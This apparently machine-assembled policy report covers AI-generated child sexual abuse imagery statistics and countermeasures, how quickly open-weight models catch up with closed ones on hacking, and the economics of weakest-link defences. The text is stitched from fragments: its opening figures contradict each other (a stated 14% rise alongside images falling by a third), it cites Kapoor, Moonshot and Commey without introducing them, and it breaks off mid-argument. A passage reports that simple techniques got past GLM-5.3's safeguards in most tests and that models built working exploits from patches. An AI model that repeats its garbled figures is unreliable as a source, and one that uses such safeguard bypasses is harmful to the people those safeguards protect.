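IWF assessed 4,586 AI-generated images and 3,443 AI-generated videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, a total of 8,029 items. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the total rose by 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024. Only 13 of those were videos, so the number of images IWF found fell by about a third in 2025, and videos accounted for all of the growth.

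The Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. These figures count only what analysts found and assessed as illegal under British law. They don't measure how much material exists or how many children it depicts, since one offender may make many images of the same child. Analysts label an item as AI-generated only when its source or the file's metadata indicates that it is, so they may record some AI-generated images as photographs. They also can't see what people keep on their own computers.

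American figures are far larger, but they mostly cover something else. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The table, which combines figures from NCMEC and EconoTimes, doesn't cover every report, and some categories may overlap.

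| AI-linked reports to the CyberTipline, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no information that police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Reports too vague to show what part AI played | Over 200,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |

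Amazon had been scanning data collected for training AI models, and all 380,000 of its reports in early 2025 concerned known abuse material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill nevertheless treated the figures for that period as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images, according to a letter to NCMEC published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The 1.5 million figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much abuse material image models have added.

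Reports from victims are another partial measure. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (CADE Project, *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, 2026). Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. A study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, cited by IWF, found that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year, so most such cases evidently never reach a hotline.

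### The load on investigators

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. AI-made imagery was a small part of that, and so far it burdens investigators more by creating doubt about each file than by adding to the volume.

An investigator who finds an unfamiliar image has to decide whether a child needs rescuing. Police may leave a child with an abuser if they mistake a photograph for a synthetic image, or spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist if they make the opposite mistake. Visible flaws used to help them tell the difference, but IWF's analysts now rarely see any beyond slight blurring. The analysts can identify some images as synthetic only because they recognize the victim and know the scene never happened.

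A synthetic image can also depict a real child. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in cases involving AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025, so investigators can't dismiss such images.

### Filtering the training data before release

Because so little can be done after an image exists, the steps a developer takes before release matter more for this harm than for most others. The developer can remove training images that match lists of known abuse images, and can use software to find and remove other sexual content. Amazon told Engadget that it scans training data, including data from the public web, to remove known abuse material (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The company did not disclose where the material came from, so NCMEC could not use Amazon's reports to find offenders or victims.

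Removing known abuse images from the training data is necessary, but a model may still be able to produce new ones. The IWF points out that image models combine concepts they learned separately. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee must also remove much lawful material, which makes the model worse at some legitimate work.

Most research on filtering training data has been on language models. According to Casper and colleagues, removing whole scientific fields from the data can keep a model from learning them, even if someone later tries to teach it those fields with a little more training. Filtering has worked less well against simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. These results suggest that filtering can help with imagery, but they don't show how much.

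People can train the missing ability back into an open model, as they can with the hacking material that Moonshot removed. Casper and colleagues think technical safeguards can at best make this laborious.

A developer also needs to test whether the filtering worked, which is legally difficult when the test could itself produce illegal images. The British government has moved to let authorized bodies such as IWF run such tests. IWF notes that companies have no legal duty to run them before release or to share the results.

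### Removing customized models, apps and payments

Sites that host AI models can delete the ones customized to make sexual images of real people. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Like restrictions on other open weights, such a ban mainly deters casual users. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 202 customized models, including some that imitated known victims of abuse.

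Many users rely on a "nudify" app, which runs a model for them, so they only have to supply a photograph. Such an app needs a web host, a way to advertise and usually a way to take payments, so app stores, advertising companies and card networks can each refuse to serve it. They can do this whether the app uses an open model or a closed one.

Cases in schools suggest these measures could prevent a good deal of harm, because many teenagers who would use an app wouldn't customize a model themselves. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked 11 boys to making or sharing the images. In South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of the people arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes were teenagers. But new apps can replace the ones that disappear, and someone who runs an open model privately doesn't need a payment company.

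### Matching and taking down images

Once an image circulates, platforms can recognize copies by their hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from the file. The IWF adds realistic AI-generated abuse images to the same hash list as photographs, and platforms compare new uploads with the list. StopNCII offers a similar service to adults, whose own devices calculate the hash so that they don't have to send anyone the image.

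Matching works well against repeated sharing of one image. It can't recognize a newly generated image, and a model can make another each time a platform blocks the last. For matching to work, an adult victim also has to know that the image exists and have a copy of it. Platforms can't easily check what people send in encrypted messages.

Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required websites and apps that host user content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a victim's valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The act covers AI-made images of identifiable people as well as real photographs, and it makes publishing them, or threatening to, a crime. It doesn't prohibit making an image and keeping it private. Everyone in a school could also see a published image before the 48-hour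 deadline passes.

### Criminal law in late 2026

Criminal law is the main remaining measure that applies to creating the output. Police rarely see what happens on a private computer, so the law works mostly by deterrence. The table shows how the law treats AI-generated sexual imagery of children.

| Place | Making the imagery | Supplying a model designed to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Illegal, whether or not it looks realistic | Illegal |
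| United States | Open to federal prosecution, and 45 states have explicit laws | No specific federal crime as of March 2026 |
| European Union | Depends on the country | EU-wide ban proposed, still under negotiation in March 2026 |

The British ban on adapting or distributing such models was in place by October, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). In the same month, IWF (2026) was still urging the EU to act. Differences between national laws hinder joint investigations. In February 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in a case about fully AI-generated material. Europol, which supported them, said the lack of national laws had made the work exceptionally difficult.

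A ban on supplying tools is especially useful because one conviction can stop a customized model before hundreds of people use it. But the ban applies to models designed for abuse, so it wouldn't normally prevent a developer from releasing a general-purpose image model that others later modify.

Laws on images of adults vary more. Britain has made it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. South Korea goes further by punishing people who possess or view sexual deepfakes. The American act applies once an image is published.

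### How much of the harm lies in creation?

The American approach reflects a serious objection to treating these harms as complete once the image is generated. On this view, an image that nobody else sees resembles a private fantasy, and most of the damage to the victim's reputation, work and relationships comes from distribution. If so, takedown duties and matching address most of the problem, and defense is easier than Kapoor and colleagues thought.

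The objection is strongest for images of adults that never leave the maker's computer. Even then, the victim has lost control over a sexual depiction of herself, and she can't know whether the person who made it will keep it private.

There is a similar legal dispute over AI-generated abuse imagery of children. The Council of the EU has proposed an exemption for personal use, and an American district court found that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of such material, though not its production. The IWF opposes such exceptions because offenders train models on photographs of real victims, so survivors face new images of their abuse years later.

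IWF also argues that viewing the material makes contact offenses more likely. It cites an anonymous survey of 5,171 people, in which 37% said they had sought contact with children after viewing abuse material. The survey was not specific to AI imagery, its respondents may differ from other offenders, and it can't show that viewing caused the contact. The argument about harm to real victims doesn't depend on this survey.

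"Complete at generation" is therefore best understood to mean that at least some harm has occurred before any outside defense can act. Distribution may then multiply that harm many times.

### What a new model adds to the old ones

Open image models have circulated since 2022, and offenders will keep using them whatever a developer releases next. If a new model doesn't make still images more realistic or easier to produce than older models do, its marginal risk may be small even though the harm is grave. For the same reason, careful filtering of a new model can't prevent the harm that older ones make possible.

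But the older models don't offer every capability. IWF's count of videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, as realistic video generation became widely available. The increase shows how quickly offenders can take up a new capability, though not which models they used or how many of the videos an open release made possible. IWF expects advances in closed models to reach open tools within months. A developer planning an open release therefore has to compare the model with what offenders can already do in each medium, including video and sound, and filter the training data while it still controls the model.

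## How long do defenders have before a capability is open to everyone?

Defenders usually get some warning before a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone, because closed models tend to acquire it first. In 2026, open-weight models reached a given level of hacking ability roughly four to seven months after the best closed models. That is enough time to patch an urgent flaw, but not to replace old hospital equipment, phase in rules on DNA orders, or develop a vaccine, even at the speed of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

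### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time defenders have to prepare the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when that capability is widely available. Governments and companies can use this time, for example, to train staff at power companies, add new AI tools to security software or stockpile protective equipment.

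The buffer always ends because any given level of ability gets cheaper to reproduce, even as the best AI model gets more expensive to train every year. Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are best at the time, and a government can pursue it by watching the few companies with enough computing power to train them. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a high-end gaming chip is often enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the research group's measurements, reports that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier even sooner, within a year.

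Most catastrophic misuse falls under fixed-capability targets. If this year's best model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, that help will be just as dangerous next year, when better models exist. Toner concludes that trying to permanently prevent such a capability from spreading would fail and would threaten people's freedom. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

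One objection is that the frontier matters most, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this approach works to some extent. It works best when a model can do most of the defensive work itself, such as searching code for flaws, and less well when people have to build and install something.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new capabilities private for a while, which delays its end, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities more clearly, which makes it start earlier. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, or the preparations too difficult, to prevent attacks that cause enormous damage. She is especially pessimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

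### How far behind open models are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same hacking tasks and finding the earlier closed model that did about as well as the open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it only matched one from November 2025.

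*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a smaller lag using an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

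Among the other estimates, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, including some whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
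| AISI | Long simulated attacks (GLM-5.2) | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months |

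The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tasks. A long attack requires a model to keep planning and recover from mistakes, so a model can be good at each step and still get stuck. AISI is less confident in its result for long attacks because it comes from fewer tests. Public questions probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can train on those questions, deliberately or not. The date of an estimate also matters, because the lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model, as Kimi's developer did in November.

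A lag in months also doesn't measure how much worse the open model is, because the same lag means a larger difference in ability when closed models improve faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open ones can.

Defenders had an adaptation buffer in 2026, starting in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners and withheld it from everyone else. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model, four to five months later, in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues published this analysis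 for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview overall. Counting Barry's six to seven months back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners used the buffer to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repairs were slower, at least in open-source projects, where maintainers had patched only 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported by early November.

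### Why attackers may need less time, or more

The lag between two releases doesn't show when a particular attacker gets the capability, because some attackers get it sooner from a substitute, such as a stolen copy or, as Commey also notes, a model they trained on a closed model's answers. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If attackers steal such a model before anyone outside the company knows what it can do, they have the capability before the defenders' buffer begins.

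Other attackers need longer. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser in an offline test. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000, including the work of building a realistic test environment. A criminal who copied someone else's setup could avoid much of that expense.

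Attackers can also gain a capability without any new model release. Toner mentions that somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. If the technique became public, defenders would have almost no time to prepare.

Once attackers have a new tool, they may also put it to use faster than defenders can. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

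### Defenses that take longer than the buffer

The next table compares several defenses with a buffer of four to seven months. The comparison is only rough for biology, because AISI warns against applying its estimate to capabilities other than hacking. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) takes the figure for completed repairs, an average for the software sector, from the security company Edgescan.

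| Defense | Time it takes | Ready within four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a patch for a serious flaw | About two weeks in the spring of 2026 | Yes |
| Complete the repair of a known flaw | About 63 days on average | Yes, if somebody finds the flaw early enough |
| Update a factory machine | Up to 6 or 12 months, until the next planned stop | Often too late |
| Replace an old infusion pump or valve controller | Decades, if the owner waits until it wears out | Too late |
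| Phase in the US rules on DNA orders | 340 days after the announcement | Too late |
| Develop a vaccine as fast as for COVID-19 | 326 days after scientists publish the genome | Too late |
| Develop a vaccine in 100 days | 100 days after somebody recognizes the threat | Yes, but nobody has done it yet |

For ordinary software, whether defenders can repair a flaw in time depends on how early they find it. If a repair takes 63 days and the buffer lasts four months, they have to find the flaw in the first two months. If the buffer lasted only 64 days, like Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Raschka's index, they would have to find it within a day.

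The White House missed the original deadline for issuing the DNA rules by 15 months. The delay in the rules is more than two years if we count from that deadline.

Scientists can't design a vaccine for an attacker's virus until they have seen the virus, so a longer buffer before an AI capability is open to everyone doesn't let them start earlier. But it does give governments time to prepare defenses that could help against many pathogens, such as prototype vaccines and stockpiles of masks.

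Governments can also start the slow defenses before AI reaches the dangerous level, which is why Toner strongly emphasizes forecasting. A year of clear warning before the closed model appeared would be enough for most of the work in the table, but not for replacing old equipment or developing a vaccine against an unknown virus.

### Why early access helps defenders

If a developer gives everyone the same model on the same day, attackers may still exploit a flaw before defenders fix it because attacking takes fewer steps. Landolt and colleagues study this with a game in which an AI company decides when to release a model, and then an attacker and a defender race to exploit or repair the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a working attack, while the defender has to find the flaw and write, test and release a patch, which users then install gradually over nine weeks.

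Each round of the game lasts a week, and each step has a certain chance of succeeding in that week, depending on the AI model. If the chance is *p*, the step takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the attacker's weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of writing an attack at 0.26, so the attacker needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks.

A defender with the same model has a chance of 0.31 of finding the flaw, 0.31 of writing a patch and 0.37 of completing the tests, and then needs one week to release the patch:

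1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks.

The table shows this result with two other cases, calculated in the same way from the paper's rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

| Attacker has | Defender has | Attack ready after | Patch released after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

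When both sides move to the better model, both get faster, but the defender's lag grows from 1.5 weeks to about three. When only the defender has the better model, the patch comes out 1.5 weeks before the attack is ready. Many users won't have installed the patch by then, so early access reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

The attacker has fewer steps but doesn't always finish first. In the same calculation with the paper's rates for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the attacker takes 39 weeks and the defender takes 35. The attacker's lead with newer models therefore also depends on the estimated chances of success, which rise faster for writing attacks than for writing patches.

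The full game includes attacks that start from a released patch. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, and the defender is hardly better off. When only the defender has Mythos Preview, attacks are about a quarter less frequent than when both have it. Withholding the model from everybody doesn't produce this benefit, because both sides then stay with GPT-4o.

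Landolt and colleagues also calculate how long the company should give defenders exclusive access if each week of waiting carries a penalty. For Mythos Preview, they get 24 weeks when the game contains two flaws and 12 when it contains one. They present this as support for early access, not as a precise schedule. The game also leaves out competition between AI companies, which may prevent a company from keeping to its schedule. GLM-5.3 appeared less than 24 weeks after Mythos Preview.

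Landolt and colleagues estimated the chances of success by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Each "expert" read benchmark results and gave estimates for five AI models. When the researchers varied the estimates according to how much the experts disagreed, early access was still the best policy in 80% to 95% of trials. But one model may make the same mistakes in all five roles, so the disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

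Some of the game's other assumptions favor the defender. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and the attacker can't get the new model until the company releases it. Commey's formula for a defender's head start drops the second assumption, so it gives early access less value when attackers can quickly find a substitute. But the game may overstate the harm, because its attacker cares only about causing damage and not about the cost of an attack. The game also treats every public release alike, whether the company publishes the weights or only offers the model through its own servers.

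### The shrinking secrecy period

Software security already has a kind of adaptation buffer for each flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the vendor usually has up to 90 days to release a patch before the researcher who reported the flaw publishes the details. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* credits Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, with popularizing the 90-day period.

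The 90-day wait protects users only if attackers don't discover the flaw in the meantime. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that researchers can no longer assume they are the only ones who have found it. AI agents make searching for flaws easier, so several people can find the same one independently. If one of them is an attacker, they may know about the flaw while the vendor still has most of the 90 days left to fix it.

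Even a small clue can reveal a flaw before its fix is released. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Open-source developers often discuss a fix in public before releasing it, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes of one fix being opened for discussion, a website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw. Those requests suggest that automated programs watch public projects for fixes, though they don't show that anyone broke in.

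The PHP flaws that set off a worldwide rush to patch in October show that secrecy can fail even when the vendor meets the usual deadline. According to Willison, researchers at the security company Wiz found the first flaw on August 19 with help from AI models and reported their findings on August 24. PHP's developers acknowledged the report four weeks later and released the patch on October 21, 58 days after receiving it. Willison explains that working attacks had been circulating since the night before because someone had leaked information from the disclosure process.

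Working out an attack from a released patch used to require rare expertise, which gave users time to install the patch. In Anthropic's tests, its AI model Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

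In October, Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could do similar work. Mozilla publishes some Firefox fixes before they reach users in an update. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions the researchers tried, using only information available when each was released. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed despite costing about $100,000, so the result doesn't apply to every program.

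Real attackers have also been fast. Digital Today reports that attackers targeted a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure. Speed alone doesn't prove that these attackers used AI. But because repairs take 63 days on average, most systems are exposed to anyone who can work this quickly.

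Developers can respond by keeping a fix private until they are ready to ship it and by shipping updates more often. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. According to a comment on Schneier (2026), *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Madhavapeddy also suggests virtual patching, in which a network service blocks known attacks before they reach an unpatched program.

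Fixing flaws privately means fewer volunteers can check the code, and updating faster leaves less time for testing. The game by Landolt and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how fast installation would have to be. Attackers stop studying patches to find the flaws they fix when about 45% of all systems install a given patch each week, so that every system has it in a little over two weeks. The average in the software sector is only about 11% a week.

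## How many defenders have to succeed?

One developer can write a patch that millions of people need, but the patch protects only the computers that install it. Writing the patch is a best-shot defense, meaning that the best single effort can succeed for everyone. Installing it is closer to a weakest-link defense, which is only as strong as its least protected member. This difference helps show who needs an AI model before attackers have it, because a few expert teams can write patches for everybody but can't install them on everybody's machines.

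### The lowest dyke and the best shot

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" in 1983. Brooks retells the weakest-link example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The people of a low-lying island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, however high the others are. In the best-shot example, several batteries of anti-missile weapons surround a city and fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves everybody.

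Economists also study a third case, in which everyone's efforts add up, as when many people work on one city wall. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the efforts of *n* people and *X* is the protection they all get, the three rules are:

- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*), as Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, writes it.
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*).
- Total effort: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *xₙ*.

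If three people contribute 1, 2 and 5 units, they get 1 unit of protection under the weakest-link rule, 5 under the best-shot rule and 8 under total effort.

Brooks objects that the islanders don't have to depend on the lowest dyke, because a cautious owner can build one along the border with a careless neighbor. This costs more, since two people who share a square island need dykes along its four sides if they cooperate, and a fifth dyke of the same length if one walls off the other. Companies do something similar when they divide a network into segments.

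### What the odds look like

Suppose a company has 200 sites on one undivided network, and each has a 99% chance of keeping an attacker out. If the sites' chances are independent, the chance that all of them keep the attacker out is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. Now suppose ten teams are looking for a fix and each has only a 20% chance of finding one. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so at least one succeeds 89% of the time.

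| Goal | Chance for each member | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 sites hold | 99% | 13% |
| All 200 sites hold | 99.9% | 82% |
| At least one of 10 teams finds a fix | 20% | 89% |
| At least one of 20 teams finds a fix | 20% | 99% |

The 13% matters only if one break-in endangers the whole company. If the 200 sites were separate businesses with separate networks, an average of two would be breached and the other 198 would be fine.

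These figures also change if the members tend to succeed or fail together. Ten teams that all use the same AI model may miss the same flaws. Suppose the model can recognize only a quarter of flaws, and a team using it finds each of those 80% of the time. Each team still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 89% to 25%, because all ten miss the other flaws.

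Correlation has the opposite effect on the 200 sites. If they all run the same software and can fail only through a flaw in it, the chance that every site holds rises from 13% to 99%. But in the remaining 1% of cases, all 200 fail at once, which may be much harder to recover from than two separate break-ins.

### Who leaves the work to others

People may also contribute less when they expect someone else to do the job. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models this by giving each participant a value *v* if the system works and a cost *c* for each unit of effort. Participants keep adding effort until the next unit is worth less to them than *c*.

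Under the best-shot and total-effort rules, the participant with the highest ratio of value to cost makes all the effort, and the others make none. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone, since nobody gains by exceeding it.

Suppose that effort *x* keeps the system safe with probability 1 − e^(−*x*). A participant working alone then stops adding effort when that probability reaches 1 − *c*/*v*. A bank that values safety at 100 times the cost of a unit of effort would stop at 99%, and a school that values it at five times the cost would stop at 80%. If either one can protect both, the bank does so and the system has a 99% chance of staying safe, but if both have to make the effort, the chance is 80%.

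Best-shot defenses have a different problem, which is free-riding. When ten schools depend on the same fix, one school pays for it and stops at 80%, because it considers only its own benefit. Together the ten value safety at 50 times the cost, so reaching 98% would be worthwhile for them. Under the weakest-link rule, 80% is the right level for these schools, because all ten would have to pay for any improvement. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) support the prediction that people free-ride most in best-shot situations and least in weakest-link ones.

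Weakest-link groups can still end up with less protection than every member wants. If everyone expects the others to neglect their dykes, nobody has a reason to build their own. Varian suggests that a legal standard of care, with liability for those who fall below it, can help by showing everyone what level of effort to expect. Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more participants with different costs join, because the group is more likely to include somebody for whom effort is very expensive.

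Many real businesses resemble the school. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year. Murphy and Stone argue that such neglect was often reasonable because vulnerable companies far outnumbered skilled criminals. AI weakens this protection by doing work that used to require a trained person.

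### Defenses with both parts

Most defenses against misuse of open models combine work that one team can do for everybody with work that many people have to do separately.

| Defense | One success can serve everyone | Many have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Writing the patch | Installing it on each system |
| Vaccination | Designing the vaccine | Vaccinating each person |
| DNA screening | Updating the screening software | Using it at every supplier |
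| Email filtering | Improving a large provider's filter | Protecting organizations that run their own mail servers |
| Checking a cloned voice | Working out a good procedure | Following it in each company and family |

The cases in the right-hand column fit the weakest-link pattern to different degrees. DNA screening comes close to Hirshleifer's island, since an attacker needs only one careless supplier. With email, a few large providers protect most users, and a badly run mail server elsewhere doesn't undo that. Cornes (2007) studies intermediate cases in which every contribution counts, but either the lowest counts most ("weaker link") or the highest does ("better shot").

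Keeping a dangerous capability private is also a weakest-link defense, because every AI developer that has the capability must keep it private. If ten companies can build such a model and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its weights from the public, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35%. In its safety framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind acknowledges that society will be effectively protected "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

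### Attacks that need several steps

Defenders have an advantage when an attacker has to complete a series of steps, because blocking any one step stops the attack. Firefox, for example, runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the program. Attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another that lets them escape the sandbox, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, so repairing either flaw stops the attack.

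Suppose an intruder has to get into a company's network, obtain an administrator's rights, reach the right server, find the valuable files and copy them out unnoticed. If the intruder passes each step with probability 0.7, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. If AI makes the intruder certain to pass two of the steps, the probability doubles to 0.7³, or 34%.

The company can bring the total back to 17% without undoing what AI did at those two steps, by halving the intruder's chance at any one of the other three. A perfect block at one step, such as keeping the files on a computer with no connection to the network, would stop this attack however good the AI was at the other steps.

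This calculation can make defenders look safer than they are, for three reasons.

**Alternative routes.** An intruder might get into the network through a phishing email, which works 50% of the time, or a software flaw, which works 40% of the time. An intruder who tries both gets in 70% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.6). If the company stops all phishing, the intruder still gets in 40% of the time, and the whole attack still succeeds 10% of the time. The company has to close every route to block the step completely, so the step itself is a weakest-link problem.

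**Differences between attackers.** Suppose half of all intruders pass each step 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average pass rate is still 70% per step, but the average chance of completing all five steps is 31%, because the skilled intruders are good at every step. Anterola and colleagues leave this correlation out of their calculations for cyberattacks.

If each attack has a 17% chance of success, an intruder who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once 84% of the time. If each has a 34% chance, that rises to over 98%. AI reduces the work each attempt takes, though a failed attack may alert the company and make the next one harder.

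Repairing software also takes several steps, but here the defender is at a disadvantage because they have to complete all of them. Cosandal and colleagues model how to divide a fixed amount of effort between discovering flaws and patching them. In their model, the expected number of exploits is lowest when the rate of discovery equals the rate of patching minus the patching needed to keep up with new flaws.

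### When more effort on both sides helps defenders

An open model that finds flaws makes both attackers and defenders more capable. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe explain why equal increases on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model of software has *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender independently finds and removes *D*, and neither number can exceed *N*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

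*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws only the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker to find alone. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this point saturation. Defenders do even better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they use the same AI tools.

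Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

1. Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
2. With enough investment, defenders can fully protect every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, attackers can find a gap.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but does real damage if it succeeds at even one.

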